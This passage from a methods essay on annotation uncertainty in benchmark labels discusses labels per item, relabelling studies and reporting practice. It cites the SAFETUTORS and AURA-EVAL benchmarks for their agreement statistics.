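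If 75 annotators share 1,500 labels equally, the annotator and residual terms in the variance formula for an average score stay the same however they distribute the labels across items. Only the item term changes.

| Images | Labels for each image | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 1 | 1.7 |
| 500 | 3 | 2.1 |
| 150 | 10 | 3.0 |

Riley and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. For both language pairs, having one annotator rate each document gave more stable rankings than having two annotators rate each of half as many documents. They recommend a single rating per item.

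Homan and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion for a different kind of score, the mean absolute error, which is the average gap between a model's mean rating for an item and the people's mean rating. They fitted statistical models to real sets of labels, including five ratings for each of 107,620 comments, and used these models to simulate any number of ratings. As in the later study by Pandita and colleagues, model A behaved like the people and model B differed slightly from them. For a fixed budget, the comparison became more sensitive as the researchers collected more ratings on fewer items, up to 100 ratings per item. With 1,000 items, they needed at least 25 ratings per item to get a significant result.

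Most of the conflict comes from the choice of score. Averaging across items lets one annotator's overly high rating offset another's overly low one, but absolute errors add up because a miss in either direction counts against the model. Suppose people's ratings of an image, on a scale from 0 to 1, typically lie 0.2 from the image's true average, and the models' ratings vary as much. Model A is right on average, and model B is 0.05 too high on every image. With five ratings per image from the people and from each model, the expected errors are 0.101 for A and 0.109 for B, so random variation in the ratings hides nearly all of the difference. With 100 ratings, the errors are 0.023 and 0.051.

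Another score in the same study fits this explanation. It is the share of items on which model A comes closer than model B to the human ratings. Small changes in an item's mean rating rarely change which model is closer, and this score benefited more from extra items than from extra ratings.

The studies differ in other ways that push in the same direction:

- The simulations spread model B's mistakes at random over all the items, so a few items are enough to reveal them. Real models fail on particular kinds of item, which a small set can miss altogether.
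- Riley and colleagues employed professional translators and warn that their advice may not suit less expert annotators, whose ratings may vary more. They also had only three ratings per document, so they could compare one with two but not with 20.
- Where everyone labels everything, more labels per item also means more people. Some of the benefit comes from having more people, and a team can have that with one label per item by sharing out the work.

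In simulations by Pandita and colleagues, tracking annotators raised the best number of labels per item. For mean absolute error, it rose from 40 to 100 on DICES and from 9 to 20 on the toxicity comments. For accuracy on the comments, however, one label per comment did best. Only five people rated each comment, so a simulation that draws 20 ratings per comment mostly repeats the same ones. When Pandita and colleagues cut DICES down to five annotators, its results resembled those for the comments. The apparent advantage of few labels may therefore come partly from the small number of annotators in the original data.

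A team that ranks models by an average rating should collect one or two labels per item from many annotators, and have the same person rate all the models' answers to an item. A team needs dozens of labels per item if it scores models against the spread of annotators' labels on each item, or if it wants to draw conclusions about individual items. Riley and colleagues cite earlier work that needed at least 15 crowd workers' ratings to score a single translation well.

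Many meme benchmarks fall between these cases, because they publish a majority label for each item but use it only to calculate an average. Their developers could collect three labels for every meme and 20 or more for a random sample. The sample would show how often the majority of three labels differs from the majority of 20 or more, and the remaining memes would keep the benchmark varied.

### Labelling the same material again

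Resampling only reuses the annotators a team already has, so testing whether labels reproduce requires collecting them again. Inel, Draws and Aroyo (2023), in *Collect, Measure, Repeat*, looked for repeated labelling projects and found only a handful. The most useful one for video used ten short English news broadcasts. Crowd workers watched each broadcast and chose the relevant concepts, such as people or places, from a list that software had extracted. Fifteen people labelled each video in each of three rounds, at least three months apart.

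| Type of concept | Krippendorff's alpha within each round | Rank correlation between rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Any type | 0.40–0.44 | 0.90 |
| Events | 0.37–0.44 | 0.89–0.90 |
| People | 0.39–0.41 | 0.90–0.91 |
| Locations | 0.30–0.38 | 0.89–0.91 |
| Organisations | 0.25–0.30 | 0.85–0.87 |

The share of workers who found a concept relevant was much the same in every round, even though a team applying the usual cut-offs would discard all of these labels. The formula for the reliability of an average, given earlier, predicts this stability. With 15 annotators and alphas between 0.25 and 0.44, it gives a reliability of 0.83 to 0.92. With the usual three annotators, it gives only 0.50 to 0.70.

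Inel and colleagues also found that two workers from different rounds agreed about as often as two from the same round. The disagreement was therefore reproducible, and they conclude that it is a property of the task.

The labels may be somewhat less reproducible than the study design makes them look. Workers could take part in more than one round, so some of the stability may come from the same people giving the same answers. A high correlation between rounds is also weak evidence that majority labels are stable. If 52% of workers tick a concept in one round and 48% in the next, the correlation barely changes, but the recorded label flips. A benchmark team that repeats its labelling should report how many final labels changed.

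Labels for facial expressions reproduced poorly. Four pools of workers, one each from Mexico City, Kuala Lumpur and Budapest and one from several countries, chose from 30 emotions to label about 1,000 clips of roughly five seconds each. Agreement ranged from 0.13 in the international pool to 0.50 in the Budapest pool, and most correlations between pools were weak. Inel and colleagues attribute this to people from different backgrounds interpreting emotions differently. That may be right, but each pool supplied only two labels per clip. The average of two annotators whose agreement is 0.25 has a reliability of 0.40, so two pools from the same city would also have correlated poorly. Repeating the study with 15 people per pool would show how much of the difference is cultural.

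Labels can also change over time. In 2019, researchers repeated a 2001 test in which people had rated the similarity of 353 pairs of words. Two new rounds of ratings correlated at 0.95 with each other, but at 0.84 and 0.87 with the original. Some scores changed greatly. The score for "Maradona" and "football" fell from high to very low, as did the score for "Arafat" and "peace". The new annotators came from a different platform, so time may not be the only cause. Memes depend on current events much more than word pairs do, so a label such as "harmful" may become outdated within a few years.

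Relabeling a whole benchmark is expensive, but a team can often afford to relabel a random sample. If a new panel labels 200 items and the final label changes on 30 of them, the team can report a change rate of 15%, with a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 20%. The new panel should follow the same guidelines and the same procedure for settling disagreements, and should include nobody from the old one.

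### What dataset papers report

Few papers give readers enough information to judge the uncertainty in their labels. In the survey by Klie and colleagues, 52% of the 298 publications whose datasets people had labelled or written reported an agreement figure, and about half of these did not interpret it. Of 288 agreement figures, 91 came from only part of the dataset, typically 200 items. Klie and colleagues found no confidence intervals for agreement figures. They recommend labelling at least 500 items several times, which gives a margin of about 0.05 either way when agreement is near 0.8. Nearly half of the papers that had to reduce several labels per item to one did not clearly say how they had done so.

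Only 18% reported an estimate of how many final labels were wrong, usually after checking a small sample. Such checks can be misleading. TACRED's makers inspected 300 items and estimated that 6.7% of the labels were wrong, but other researchers later inspected all the items and arrived at the 24% mentioned earlier. Klie and colleagues use the case to argue for larger samples. But chance in picking the 300 items cannot explain the gap if they were a random sample, because the 95% interval would run from about 4% to 10%. The two groups of checkers probably applied different standards, and an interval based on items alone does not account for that difference.

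The survey by Klie and colleagues covers mostly well-known text datasets. One author read and labelled all the publications, so the survey has no agreement figure of its own. Klie and colleagues acknowledge this and say they rechecked the labels several times.

Two benchmarks from 2026 report much more than was usual in that survey. Both consist of text, but other teams could report the same figures for images or video. *SAFETUTORS* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI tutors harm learning, for example by giving students the answer. The team generated student questions meant to provoke 11 kinds of harm, and several groups of people checked them. In one check, crowd workers judged whether each question matched its assigned kind of harm, answering "aligned", "not aligned" or "unsure". On 152 of 3,600 items (4.2%), three workers gave three different answers and a senior researcher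 decided. In other checks, 57 of 1,500 items passed as realistic questions but seemed to belong to a different kind of harm. The senior researcher removed 21 and kept 36 with a "cross-category" flag, so users of the benchmark can recalculate the scores without the ambiguous items.

The 4.2% understates the disagreement because it leaves out every item on which the workers split two to one. It is also unclear how many items the percentage is based on. The paper reports that 24 workers each labelled 150 items, which makes 3,600 labels, or three for each of 1,200 items. In that case, 152 items would be 12.7%. But a table in the same paper lists 3,600 items with 10,800 labels, which would make 4.2% correct. A file with the individual labels would settle the question.

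*AURA-EVAL* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents notice risks when they use tools such as email or a file system. A panel of AI models judges the agents' behaviour, and three people independently labelled 243 samples to check the panel. They were unanimous on 165 samples, split two to one on 67 and gave three different answers on 11. A reader can recompute the paper's observed agreement from these counts: (165 + 67 ÷ 3) ÷ 243 = 0.771.

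The paper calculates agreement among people from their individual labels and uses the final labels only to score the AI judges. The propaganda-meme project, by contrast, compared its annotators with labels that they had helped to settle. Shang and colleagues also report agreement separately for each of their three questions, and they limit their claims accordingly:

| Question | Krippendorff's alpha among the three people | AI judges' match with the people's final label |
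|---|---|---|
| Did the agent notice the risk? | 0.51 | 68.2% |
| What kind of action did it take? | 0.73 | 81.6% |
| Was the action safe? | 0.76 | 78.6% |

People agreed least about whether an agent had noticed the risk, so the main results are based on the other two questions. The match rate on safety comes from 84 samples and has a 95% interval of 68.7% to 86.0%.

Shang and colleagues compute the interval for the main result by resampling whole scenarios instead of single items, because the benchmark's 1,249 items are variations on 157 original scenarios, and variations on one scenario tend to give similar results. The three AI judges stay the same in every draw, so the interval does not include the effect of choosing other judges. The team tested that effect separately on four models from the same companies as the judges. For each model, they replaced the judge from its own company with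 one from another company and counted the safe actions again. The share of safe actions moved by at most 2.0 points, while the smallest gap between the groups of models under comparison was 12.9 points. This suggests that favouritism had little effect on the comparison, but it is weaker evidence about mistakes that all AI judges share, which only the comparison with people can reveal.

### What to publish

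Most of the useful figures require one file that lists each annotator's label for each item, with a code for the annotator. Pandita and colleagues note that public benchmarks often omit these codes. Without them, nobody can calculate the annotator variance or run the full bootstrap. The codes should be arbitrary, because an account number from a crowdsourcing platform, combined with age and nationality, may identify a person.

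With the same file, a team can score every model against the majority label, each annotator's labels and the vote shares, and also on only the items where everyone agreed. If model A leads under all of these, its lead does not come from how the team settled disagreements. If the order changes, as it did when STABLEVAL counted ties differently, readers need to know which choice puts which model ahead.

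| What to publish | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Individual labels, with a code for each annotator | How much annotators differ, and what answer key another voting rule would produce |
| Agreement between annotators before any discussion | How closely people who work alone reproduce one another's labels |
| Agreement for each category | Whether the labels are dependable for rare categories, which an overall figure can hide |
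| Overlap matrix | Which categories annotators tend to choose together, and which ones they use in place of each other |
| Number of labels changed and items dropped at each step | How far the answer key depends on the way the team settled disputes, and how much of the original material the scores cover |
| Who made the final decisions, and what they had read beforehand | Whose judgement the labels record, and whether earlier answers may have influenced it |
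| Model scores, and the gaps between them, with intervals that cover both items and annotators | Whether a lead is larger than the change that other items and other annotators would cause |
| Model scores under alternative labels | Whether the ranking depends on how the team turned several answers into one |
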